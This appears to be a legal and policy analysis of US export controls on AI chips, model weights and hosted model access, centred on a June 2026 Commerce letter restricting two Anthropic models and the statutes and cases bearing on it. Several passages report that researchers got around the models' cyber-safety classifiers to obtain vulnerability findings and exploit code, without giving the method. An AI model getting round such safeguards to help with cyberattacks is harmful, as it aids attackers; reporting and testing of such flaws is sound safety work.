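If a Norwegian data center plans to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, its supplier needs a license to ship the chips, because they count as 15.8 million units, which is over the limit. Renting out 700 would stay under it. If the data center buys the chips for Norwegian customers and later switches them to the Chinese company, the operator itself needs the license. Splitting the work among several sites that it runs as one system does not avoid the limit, because BIS counts linked data centers together. Operators that were already above the limit have 90 days to get a license, or "face future export restrictions". The control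 does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online stores.

The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transactions. A supplier therefore needs a license to send chips to a Brazilian bank building its own cluster, but only has to report shipments to an American cloud company in São Paulo. BIS also restored the pre-2025 chip license requirements for country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Poland is in none of these groups, so buyers there no longer face the worldwide license requirement or the cap.

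### What this leaves uncontrolled

Now that entry 4E091 is gone, the Polish telephone company that would have faced a presumption of denial in 2025 can buy a copy of a closed frontier model without a license under that entry. The seller does not have to check the buyer's guards, staff or network connections, and the foreign direct product rule for weights no longer applies to anything. Unless another entry covers them, the weights of the most capable closed models are now EAR99 and usually need no license. General restrictions still apply, such as those on organizations on the Entity List and on weapons-related uses.

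Controls on computing power are a partial substitute, and they work much better against training than against the use of a finished model. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second each, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so no company would train a frontier model that way. Running a model takes far less computing power. A model with 400 billion weights takes up 800 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so ten chips can just hold it. Even allowing for working memory, a company that had obtained the weights could run dozens of copies within a limit of 760 chips.

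The new control also does not cover training inside the United States. If a Chinese company rents chips in Virginia, nobody exports the chips, so the control does not apply. In 2025 the company would at least have needed a license to take the finished weights to Beijing, but that requirement ended with the entry. BIS can still impose a license requirement on a particular developer through an is-informed letter, a power it had used against Anthropic five months earlier.

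## What happened when Washington restricted two running models in June 2026?

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no way to tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Two weeks later the department allowed a list of organizations to use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the restrictions on both models.

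### Two versions of one model

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share an underlying model and differ in their safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that might help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organizations for defensive work, such as finding and fixing flaws in their own software. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits such flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts.

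The group belonged to Project Glasswing, which Anthropic had started in April with an earlier Mythos model and 12 American companies. The government already had a say in who could join. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave officials a list of 111 further organizations, many of them abroad, and that the administration approved it. It also cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A person close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when officials asked. But the additions damaged trust, and the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

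On June 2, a week before the release, President Trump had signed an executive order on reviewing such models. *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the NSA would decide which models qualified, using classified tests of their ability to find and exploit software flaws. A developer could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, some of whom the developer and officials would choose together. The order states that nothing in this part authorizes a mandatory license for releasing AI models.

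The framework did not exist yet when Fable 5 came out, but Anthropic had worked with the government to test the safeguards. A person close to the company said it had told officials several times about the planned release and that nobody had objected.

### The letter of June 12

The objection came through Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, whose researchers had been testing Fable 5. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that the researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. At least five other companies contacted officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat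 without giving details. Anthropic left them up, and the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m.

Washington restricted the two models through an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* summarizes its terms. Anthropic needed a license to send either model out of the United States, to transfer it between or within foreign countries, or to release it to a foreign person in the United States. The requirement would stay in force until BIS revised or withdrew it, and a violation could bring civil and criminal penalties. Lutnick relied on a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies and on a provision about foreign military intelligence. One customer soon challenged this legal basis in court.

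The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), interprets the letter as treating hosted access itself as a controlled release. Anthropic therefore needed a license for every foreign customer who used Fable 5 and for its own foreign employees in California.

To cut off only these people, Anthropic would have had to know each user's location and citizenship or immigration status. The letter covered use from abroad and use by foreigners in the United States, so a French student needed a license whether in Paris or Boston, though a permanent resident in Boston did not. An internet address roughly shows a user's location, but neither it nor a credit card shows citizenship or immigration status. Many businesses also build Anthropic's models into their own products, and Anthropic never deals directly with the users of those products.

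Anthropic had no system for checking any of this in real time. By about 10 p.m. it had taken both models offline for all users, including American citizens. Its other models stayed available.

### Two accounts of the flaw

Amazon's researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Officials and Anthropic disagreed about how much this mattered.

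David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that senior officials described the controls as a last resort after hours of talks. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by pausing access while it worked on a fix. Nolan also cites a report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the technique. The evidence is unclear, and Anthropic said officials had never raised the suspicion.

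Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, that the letter contained no specifics and that the company had received only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw. The vulnerabilities in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known, and other public models could find them too. When Anthropic later tested a range of models, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions people defending their own systems would ask.

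Anthropic has the better case on the flaw. It named the models it compared, while the government published no technical findings. Anthropic was defending its own product, and Moussouris had received the report from Anthropic, but an official who doubted them could have released the evidence. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, as S&P Global (2026) reports. Asked whether BIS had done that analysis, Kessler pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body elsewhere in the department. Anthropic says that researchers from that center tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

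The officials' broader worry is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic itself considered Fable 5 too dangerous to release without safeguards. The public version's safety therefore depended on those safeguards. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that if users could easily bypass them, the model might pose a risk that justifies government intervention. One narrow flaw does not show that the safeguards were easy to bypass in general, and no tester had found a method that unlocked a wide range of attacks, though Anthropic expected that someone eventually would.

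A flaw in Fable 5's safeguards also cannot explain why the letter covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards by design and went only to vetted organizations. The dispute over the additions to Glasswing is a more likely reason. Relations were also already bad because the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose. Sacks denied that this had anything to do with the letter.

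### Approval by name

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday, June 16. Later that month Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, met Lutnick and other officials. Lutnick wrote to Brown on June 26 that Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to "trusted partners" listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. The restrictions on Fable 5 remained. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list at any time.

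Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list had more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies. If a New York bank were on the list, an Indian engineer there could now use Mythos 5 without a license, while an Indian engineer at an unlisted hospital would still need one.

The hospital's American staff had never needed a license, because the letter of June 12 did not cover American citizens in the United States. But Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only for organizations that the government had approved, so they could not use it either. In practice, the list of exemptions for foreigners determined which American organizations could use the model.

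OpenAI began a similar arrangement on the same day, without an order. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, had asked it to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to partners the government approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. According to The Next Web (2026), about 20 partners got access, and the government approved each by name. The administration decided case by case, and TechSpot could not establish what made a customer eligible.

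OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the process more mildly. The company says it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government and was limiting the release at the government's request. It adds that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users and from people defending computer systems. OpenAI accepted the limit as the quickest way to a general release, which it expected within weeks.

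The June 2 executive order had provided for developers and officials to choose early partners together, but only on a voluntary basis, and the agencies had not yet designed the framework. OpenAI could legally refuse, though it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. In July a member of Congress asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's process. That makes it hard to call the process voluntary for any company with a model as capable as Mythos 5.

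### How the controls ended

On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models. Fable 5 returned on July 1, first on Anthropic's own services and then through the cloud providers that resell it. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick's letter justified the withdrawal by citing Anthropic's commitments to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for releasing these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce could restore the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

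Anthropic announced its own, more detailed version. For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give officials early access to the model and its safeguards, and Anthropic staff will help them test. It will tell the government about serious ways around its safeguards and share its misuse reports before publishing them. It also promised staff and computing power for joint research, and help developing a voluntary industry-wide standard.

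The company had also trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99 percent of cases. When it blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. If Anthropic's tests are right, attackers lost little, since they could get the same help from weaker models.

Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post by Lutnick saying that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". No American law requires the government to approve an AI model before its release. After the license requirement for Mythos 5 ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on which other Glasswing partners, American and foreign, would get the model back.

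### How the letter differed from the Diffusion Rule

Unlike the Diffusion Rule, the June 2026 letter covered hosted access as well as copies of the weights. An American developer would not have needed a license under the Diffusion Rule to send a complete copy of its most powerful model to a Japanese bank with a secure data center, but under the letter Anthropic needed one before the same bank could use Fable 5 over the internet. Enforcing entry 4E091, which was still in the regulations, would not have kept foreign users off Fable 5.

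The two measures also defined their targets differently. The Diffusion Rule applied to every developer with a closed model above a published compute threshold, so a company could work out in advance whether it needed a license. The letter named two models from one company and set no threshold. An official told Axios that other models were not at Mythos's level, and that any future model at or above it would have to go through the administration. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick on June 18 what the criteria were, whether other models had the same abilities, and who would decide when to restore access, none of which an outside developer could determine for itself.

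The Diffusion Rule favored companies from allied countries and exempted the permanent foreign staff of American labs. By contrast, under the letter even a British employee of Anthropic needed a license to use the finished model, until June 26, when Lutnick exempted the company's staff from the requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic already barred access from within China, so the customers abroad who lost the models were mostly in countries that the United States does not treat as adversaries.

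### Speed, precision and cost

The shutdown came less than five hours after the letter arrived. The Diffusion Rule, by contrast, had given exporters four months to prepare for most of its requirements. An is-informed letter is faster partly because fewer agencies have to approve it. Kessler told the House committee that the letter had not gone through an interagency review, and that such letters do not need formal approval from the Departments of State, Defense and Energy.

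The shutdown was also fast because Anthropic ran the model on servers it controlled and could end everyone's access at once. If a foreign customer had held its own copy of the weights, neither Washington nor Anthropic could have switched that copy off. The episode is therefore good evidence that a government can quickly stop a hosted model, but almost no evidence about whether it can contain weights.

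Restoring access took much longer. The first organizations could regain access after 14 days, and Commerce lifted the controls after 18. Throughout that time, Anthropic negotiated without any published standard for what would be enough to restore access.

The letter was a very imprecise way to keep foreigners off the models, since it also cut off every American, but that may have been deliberate. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted to stop the release for everyone and used export controls because they knew Anthropic could comply only by shutting the models down. The government had asked Anthropic to withdraw the models before it mentioned foreigners, which supports at least the first claim. It is less certain that officials knew Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans. The company has since changed its privacy policy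 so that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer, and a second letter might therefore affect fewer Americans.

Many of the people who lost access to the models were using them for cyber defense, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. For Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, the main financial damage was the added risk. After the controls ended, the forecasting company FutureSearch raised its pessimistic estimate of Anthropic's value from about $627 billion to about $720 billion, while its middle estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. It estimated that lifting the controls had undone between half and three-quarters of the damage to its pessimistic forecasts. The rest remained because Commerce could restrict the models again.

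The order may also harm safety. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that it could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models. Amazon had told Anthropic about the flaw before Amazon's chief executive mentioned it to officials, and a day after that conversation the model was no longer available. A company that finds a similar flaw in its own model, or in one it has invested in, now has a reason to keep quiet about it. Anthropic's promise to report such flaws counters that incentive, but only for Anthropic.

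## Do US export statutes reach model weights and hosted access?

US export law applies when a developer sends a closed model's weights abroad or gives them to a foreign employee. It probably does not apply to ordinary hosted access, though it can apply to some of a model's answers. The June 2026 letter therefore went further than the law clearly allows. But a company would struggle to get such a letter overturned, because Congress has left the courts very little power over export decisions.

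### Weights as "technology"

ECRA lets BIS control commodities, software and technology. According to Mayer Brown, the statute's definition of technology covers any information, written down or not, needed to develop, produce or use another item. Weights are information needed to run a model. Rozenshtein calls them the cleanest fit for export control, and BIS listed them under technology in 2025.

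The definition is hard to apply to weights because it requires technology to be necessary for some other item. The drawings of a polygraph are technology for making polygraphs, but the weights are most of the model itself. One answer is that the other item is the model's code, which produces nonsense without the weights. The EAR's own definition of technology also includes the word "models", but Mayer Brown notes that this wording dates from 1996 or earlier, long before frontier AI models existed.

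A developer could argue instead that weights are software, since a file of numbers that a computer processes and no person can read looks more like object code than like a blueprint. Sending the file to Paris would still be an export, because export rules cover software too. But deemed exports do not include object code, so if a court accepted the argument, a lab could give the weights to a French engineer in California without a license. Reading weights as technology seems better, because the code tells the computer what to do and the weights are the values it uses.

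### What section 4817 requires

ECRA gives BIS a general power to keep a list of controlled items, and BIS can add model weights to that list. A second route, 50 U.S.C. § 4817, covers "emerging and foundational technologies" and involves more steps. Commerce Secretary Lutnick cited this section in the June letter.

Under the text reproduced by FindLaw, the President must lead a regular process in which Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies identify technologies that are "essential to the national security of the United States" and that certain existing controls do not cover. The agencies must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, what controls would do to its development in the United States, and how well controls would limit its spread. The process must include a period for public comment. Commerce then sets controls on the identified technologies.

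The agencies must consider foreign development, but they may still control a technology that is available elsewhere. For example, they could find that Chinese developers will match a model within six months and still decide that a six-month delay justifies controlling it. Section 4817 also requires the State Department to propose each identified technology to the relevant international control arrangements. If an arrangement has not adopted the proposal after three years, the responsible agency may decide whether national security justifies keeping the control unilaterally.

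How much weight to give foreign availability is a policy question. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, contrasts two tests. Under an incremental-risk test, officials ask whether a model adds to what an adversary can already do. Under a capability test, a dangerous ability is enough to justify control, even if others already have it. Hoefer thinks there is a serious argument for the capability test because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, and the test is also easier to apply. But it could cover nearly every frontier model. Section 4817 does not specify which test to use, though an agency that ignored foreign models would be disregarding part of the statute. Anthropic's finding that weaker models could spot the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 would have been relevant evidence in a proper section 4817 process.

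### Published weights and informational materials

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) last rewrote the EAR's exclusion for published technology and software in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). One commenter called internet posting a loophole because a website can be obscure and a posting may stay up only briefly, but BIS kept the exclusion. Open weights therefore fall outside the EAR, but only because of a regulation. BIS already controls some published encryption software, and it could try to write a similar exception for weights, subject to constitutional limits on regulating speech.

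The exclusion is less clear when a thief posts a closed model's weights on a public website. Another commenter pointed out in 2016 that the definition did not seem to address information posted by someone other than its rightful owner. BIS agreed and replied that other laws deal with such cases. Someone could therefore argue that the EAR no longer apply to anyone who downloads the weights.

Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic might have used this exclusion for Fable 5 itself, on the basis that the model was widely disseminated software. This seems unlikely to work. Millions of people may have used the model, but Anthropic never gave them a copy, let alone one they could pass on.

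Section 4817 has a separate exception that could matter more. Commerce "may not control under this subsection" any technology described in section 1702(b) of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the main statute behind US financial sanctions. Section 1702(b) protects "informational materials", such as books and films. The EAR generally lack this limit, as Harvard Law Review notes, but the provision that Lutnick cited incorporates it. It is unclear whether the limit protects an AI model, though a model's written answers look much more like publications than its weights do.

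### Hosted access before 2026

The EAR define an export as "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*. To treat a French student's use of Fable 5 in Paris as an export, the government therefore has to show that Anthropic sent an item abroad. If the student uses it in Boston, access could only be a deemed export, so the government has to show that Anthropic released technology or source code.

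Before 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had given advice on services similar to hosted access three times. In an opinion on rented computing power, BIS (2009) wrote that the service was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) because the provider did not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. The provider did not have to ask about the user's nationality. But sending the user non-public software or manuals for using the service would be an export.

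The second opinion, from January 2011, dealt with a cloud provider's foreign network administrators, who might see controlled technology that customers had stored. BIS said the provider was not an exporter and so could not be making a deemed export. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) objects that a person who shows controlled technology to a foreigner makes a deemed export whether or not they are an exporter in the ordinary sense. The objection is sound, and the opinion is a poor basis for letting a lab's foreign staff handle its weights.

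The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) addresses the closest of the three cases to a hosted AI model. A company wanted to let customers use its software in the cloud without downloading it. BIS reasoned that the software is never exported, because a foreign user sends data to a server in the United States and gets processed data back. Even foreign government agencies could use certain restricted encryption programs this way without a license. The same description fits a user who sends a prompt to a hosted model and gets an answer back. BIS added that "there may be export of technology in this context", which matters for the model's answers.

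The government could argue that these opinions are not regulations and apply only to the facts described in each request. In the 2009 opinion, the customers brought their own programs and the provider could not see what they were running, whereas Anthropic supplies the model, which is the valuable part. But in the 2014 opinion, the provider supplied the software too. BIS also did not withdraw the opinions before June 2026, though it could have. According to Mayer Brown, all three were still on the BIS website after the letter, and companies across the industry relied on them.

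### Release, object code and distillation

The 2016 rule weakened the government's position in the case of the student in Boston. Hughes Hubbard's *Commerce and State Departments Revise Technology Export Definitions* explains that a release must actually reveal controlled information to the foreign person. Briefly seeing an item, or having theoretical or potential access to it, is not necessarily enough. The student sees the model's answers without learning any of its weights.

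The government could reply that distillation lets a rival lab gain some of what the weights would have given it. Anthropic has accused Chinese labs of doing this. In response, Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reverse engineering object code. An engineer can, with difficulty, work backwards from object code to something like the source code, yet the EAR do not treat handing over object code as a deemed export. It would be odd to treat every chat as a deemed export because distillation is possible.

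The comparison only helps with users inside the United States, because sending object code abroad is an export. If the student in Paris distilled the model, that would produce new weights that behave somewhat like the original ones, which would stay where they were. Most users never try distillation. The risk of it might justify a rule against bulk access by companies that build competing models, but it does not show that answering one student's question about French history is an export.

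The export attorney Dilyn Loveless makes a more general case for the government in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Loveless points out that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. If officials believe that a flaw gives foreigners dangerous abilities, Loveless is persuaded that the cautious course is to stop access first and argue about the technical merits later. This is a good argument for having the power to stop access, but it assumes that there is a deemed export to stop.

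Under the existing rules, hosted access is probably not an export. A foreign employee in California has received technology if they can open the weights, but probably not if they can only chat with the finished model. BIS can also restrict some services that involve no export. The 2009 opinion warns that an American provider needs a license if it knows that its service will directly assist chemical or biological weapons work anywhere, or missile work in certain countries. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that the service will do so. If Anthropic learned that a customer was using Claude to design a nerve agent, this rule could apply to the hosted service even though no item had left the country.

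### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered extending ECRA to remote use. The Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 2683, would let BIS regulate foreign persons' network access to items under US export jurisdiction. Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026) reports that the House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026. The Senate referred it to its banking committee the next day, and the bill was still there in August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*.

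Supporters of the Remote Access Security Act are mainly concerned with chips. FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) says the bill would close a loophole that lets foreign adversaries use the cloud to access advanced AI chips they are not allowed to buy. But the bill's wording is broad enough to also cover access to a model, if the model is an item under US jurisdiction.

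Both Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein infer from the bill that BIS lacks this power today, since the House would not otherwise have needed to grant it. The bill is fair evidence of how lawmakers and companies understood the law, but this inference is weak as a legal argument. In 2022 a federal appeals court rejected a similar inference from a pending bill, in the case described below. It reasoned that Congress may pass a law just to settle a dispute about what an older law means, and that a bill Congress has not enacted has no legal force.

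### The model's answers

Rozenshtein offers the government a different theory, under which the export is the model's answer. The EAR define technology as information necessary for developing or using other items they cover, and those items include tools for cyberattacks. If a user in Paris gets instructions from Fable 5 for building such a tool, the instructions themselves may be technology, and Anthropic has plainly sent them abroad. This theory avoids the question of whether access is a release. It also fits the 2014 opinion, in which BIS said that a cloud service might export technology even if it did not export software.

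A user in Honduras might ask a hosted model how to build a polygraph. If the answer repeats a handbook that anyone can buy, the information is published and the EAR do not apply. If the model devises a sensor design that nobody has published, the answer could fall under 3E980, the entry for polygraph technology, and sending it to Honduras could need a license. Some answers, such as cooking recipes, are not technology under any entry. The controls therefore seem to reach some answers, and they will reach more as models produce more new information.

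A license requirement for some answers does not support a ban on all foreign access. Most answers have nothing to do with controlled items, and those that do may need a license for one country but not another. Harvard Law Review adds that the June letter was about the models and did not mention individual answers or identify the controlled items they would help make. The government also cannot easily treat access to a model as a release of every answer the model might give, because potential access does not count as a release.

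Rozenshtein accepts that a total ban would need the further justification that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the controlled answers. Anthropic and the government disagreed on the factual question of whether the filters could be trusted to do so. A narrower order could have required Anthropic to block particular kinds of answers for particular destinations.

It is also unclear who counts as the exporter of a chatbot's answer. In 2009 BIS said that a provider of computing power was not the exporter of the data its users produced. That reasoning fits a service whose users write their own programs better than it fits a chatbot, where the developer's model generates the answer and the developer's servers send it.

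### The two grounds for the June letter

Section 4817(b)(1) lets Commerce impose interim controls "by informing a person that a license is required for export". The June letter fits that description. But the power applies only to technology that the agencies have identified through the process described above. According to Kessler, the letter did not go through interagency review. Unless the agencies had already identified these models or something like them, the letter lacked the basis the section requires.

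The government could reply that interim controls would be pointless if officials had to finish a long process first, and the word "interim" does suggest urgency. But interim controls would still be useful on the stricter reading, because writing a full regulation can take months after agencies identify a technology. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018), written a month after ECRA became law, also read the statute as requiring a regular interagency process. And section 4817 covers only exports, reexports and in-country transfers, so it does not solve the problem of hosted access.

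The other ground was section 744.22(b) of the EAR. It lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license for specific exports, reexports or transfers when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The item does not have to be on the control list, so BIS could use this power even now that entry 4E091 is gone, for example if it learned that a lab was about to sell weights to a front company for Chinese military intelligence.

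The June letter covered everyone except Americans and US permanent residents. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but knows of no precedent for using the provision against all foreigners. Officials could argue that a Chinese agent might open an account from Canada without Anthropic being able to tell, which could justify controls outside China. But that argument does not explain why a British employee in Anthropic's own office needed a license, and it would leave the requirement that the exports be specific with almost no effect. Phillips-Robins (2026), in *Why Commerce's Anthropic export letter may be legally flawed*, objects more fundamentally that a hosted model involves no export for the provision to restrict.

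The letter had its strongest legal basis for stopping Anthropic from sending copies of the weights abroad. Neither of the grounds Lutnick cited seems sufficient for the letter's restrictions on hosted access, which affected far more people.

### How little a court can review

A company that thinks a federal agency has broken the law usually sues under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). A court then asks whether the agency had the power to act, followed the required procedure and gave adequate reasons. ECRA exempts nearly everything BIS does under the statute from this review.

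The leading case is the D.C. Circuit's *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo* (2022). In 2020 Commerce put Changji, which runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, China, on the Entity List over alleged forced labor. The company pointed out that the provision creating the list mentions weapons, terrorism and similar threats but not human rights. The court still refused to suspend the listing. ECRA also lets Commerce take "any other action as is necessary to carry out this subchapter" if no law prohibits it, and protecting human rights is among the statute's purposes.

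Because APA review was unavailable, Changji had to argue that Commerce had acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its powers. The court compared such claims to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw at the end of an American football game. The challenger must show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory", which is much harder than showing that it misread a statute. The court added that judges owe the government extra deference on national security, and it doubted that an agency's breach of its own regulations could support such a claim.

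This standard would defeat most of the objections to the June letter. The definition of a release and the limits of section 744.22 are in regulations, and the advisory opinions have even less legal authority. The objection that the models were not identified under section 4817 is based on a statute, but the government would answer that the section does not expressly forbid controls on other technology, and that Commerce can rely on its power to take any other necessary action. The court accepted much the same answer in Changji's case.

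The objection based on informational materials has the strongest support in the statute's text, because that exception states what Commerce "may not" do. A challenger would still have to persuade the court that a hosted model is clearly informational material. It would also have to address the letter's second ground, to which the exception does not apply.

A company could still bring constitutional claims, which have had some success in the separate dispute over the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that a federal judge in August found a violation of the company's constitutional rights. A company could also ignore a letter and, if prosecuted, argue that it had never exported anything, but few would risk criminal penalties to test that argument.

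Changing how BIS works may be a more realistic way to make it more accountable than suing it. Moloney (2025) proposes that officials give companies on the Entity List a factual justification and cite the part of ECRA they rely on. Applying the same requirement to is-informed letters would make them easier to understand and contest.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic did not sue over the June letter, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for drafting legal documents and managing cases, sued in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., on June 23, 2026 (case 1:26-cv-02225). The company had a contract to use Fable 5 and was building the model into its product. Some of its developers work from Canada, and it lost access when Anthropic switched the model off.

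Legion asked the court to cancel the directive and forbid its enforcement. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), it argued that the government had exceeded its powers under both ECRA and IEEPA. It also raised the exception for informational materials. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion also argued that no export classification covers access to a cloud-hosted model, and that every frontier model can review code for vulnerabilities. An is-informed letter can cover items that are not on the control list, which weakens the classification argument. The code-review argument is about whether the decision was sensible, which a court applying the *ultra vires* test would not examine. Courts in Washington, D.C., are bound by the Changji decision, so Legion faced the strict version of that test.

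There is no reported ruling in the case, so the government's claim that access to a hosted model is an export remains untested. Commerce withdrew the license requirement a week after Legion filed, and courts usually dismiss a case once the challenged order is withdrawn. Legion could argue that its case should continue because Commerce had reserved the right to restore the controls, and courts are wary of letting a defendant avoid judgment by temporarily stopping the challenged conduct.

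### A list entry, a temporary classification or a letter

BIS has three main ways to control a model, and some suit a new technology better than others. A published list entry such as 4E091 is the most secure legally. It rests on BIS's general power to keep a control list, applies to every developer and gives them advance notice of what they may not send. It need not be slow, since BIS issued the Diffusion Rule without first publishing a draft. The difficulty is technical, because officials have to define the dangerous models in words that will still make sense a year later.

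BIS can use a temporary classification, known as 0Y521, to control an item before it has settled on a permanent entry on the control list. The Y is replaced by the letter for the product group, so weights classified as technology would be 0E521. A classification lasts for a year unless BIS extends it. BIS used the category in January 2020 for software that helps neural networks analyze satellite images. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could do the same for AI models once it has worked out which technical features concern it. Other developers would then know whether their own models were covered.

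A letter to one company works best for a specific, urgent transaction, such as a sale to a suspect customer. The further a letter moves from that pattern, the more it resembles a general rule that only one company has to follow. The June letter set a rule about all foreigners for a single developer, and Just Security calls its breadth unprecedented.

All three methods control exports, so none can make hosted access an export if it is not one already. BIS could publish a rule amending the EAR's definition of a release, but it would still need authority from Congress. The Remote Access Security Act would provide that authority.

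Sanctions are another possibility because IEEPA covers many kinds of transactions, not only exports. The Treasury already bars certain cloud-based services to Russia. It could probably cut off a named foreign company from hosted models more easily than BIS could, though the protection for informational materials would apply to sanctions too. Harvard Law Review considers IEEPA an even shakier basis than the EAR for what Commerce did in June. The Treasury has no direct equivalent of an is-informed letter, and the existing emergency order on information technology covers imports from foreign adversaries, not exports to them.

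## Does the First Amendment limit licensing of model weights?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging freedom of speech. No court has decided whether it protects model weights. If it does, it helps developers who want to publish their weights much more than a lab that keeps them secret and wants to sell a copy abroad. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government required licenses to export encryption software and several exporters sued.

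### The encryption cases

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. US officials worried that foreign intelligence targets would use American encryption to hide their communications. Until 1996 the State Department treated encryption software as a munition, on the same list as tanks and body armor. President Clinton then moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department, which required a license for nearly every destination except Canada.

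The Commerce Department regulated encryption software more strictly than other software. The usual exclusion for published software did not apply to it, and posting the code on a website counted as an export unless the owner took steps to keep foreigners from accessing it. But the rules did not cover the same code printed on paper.

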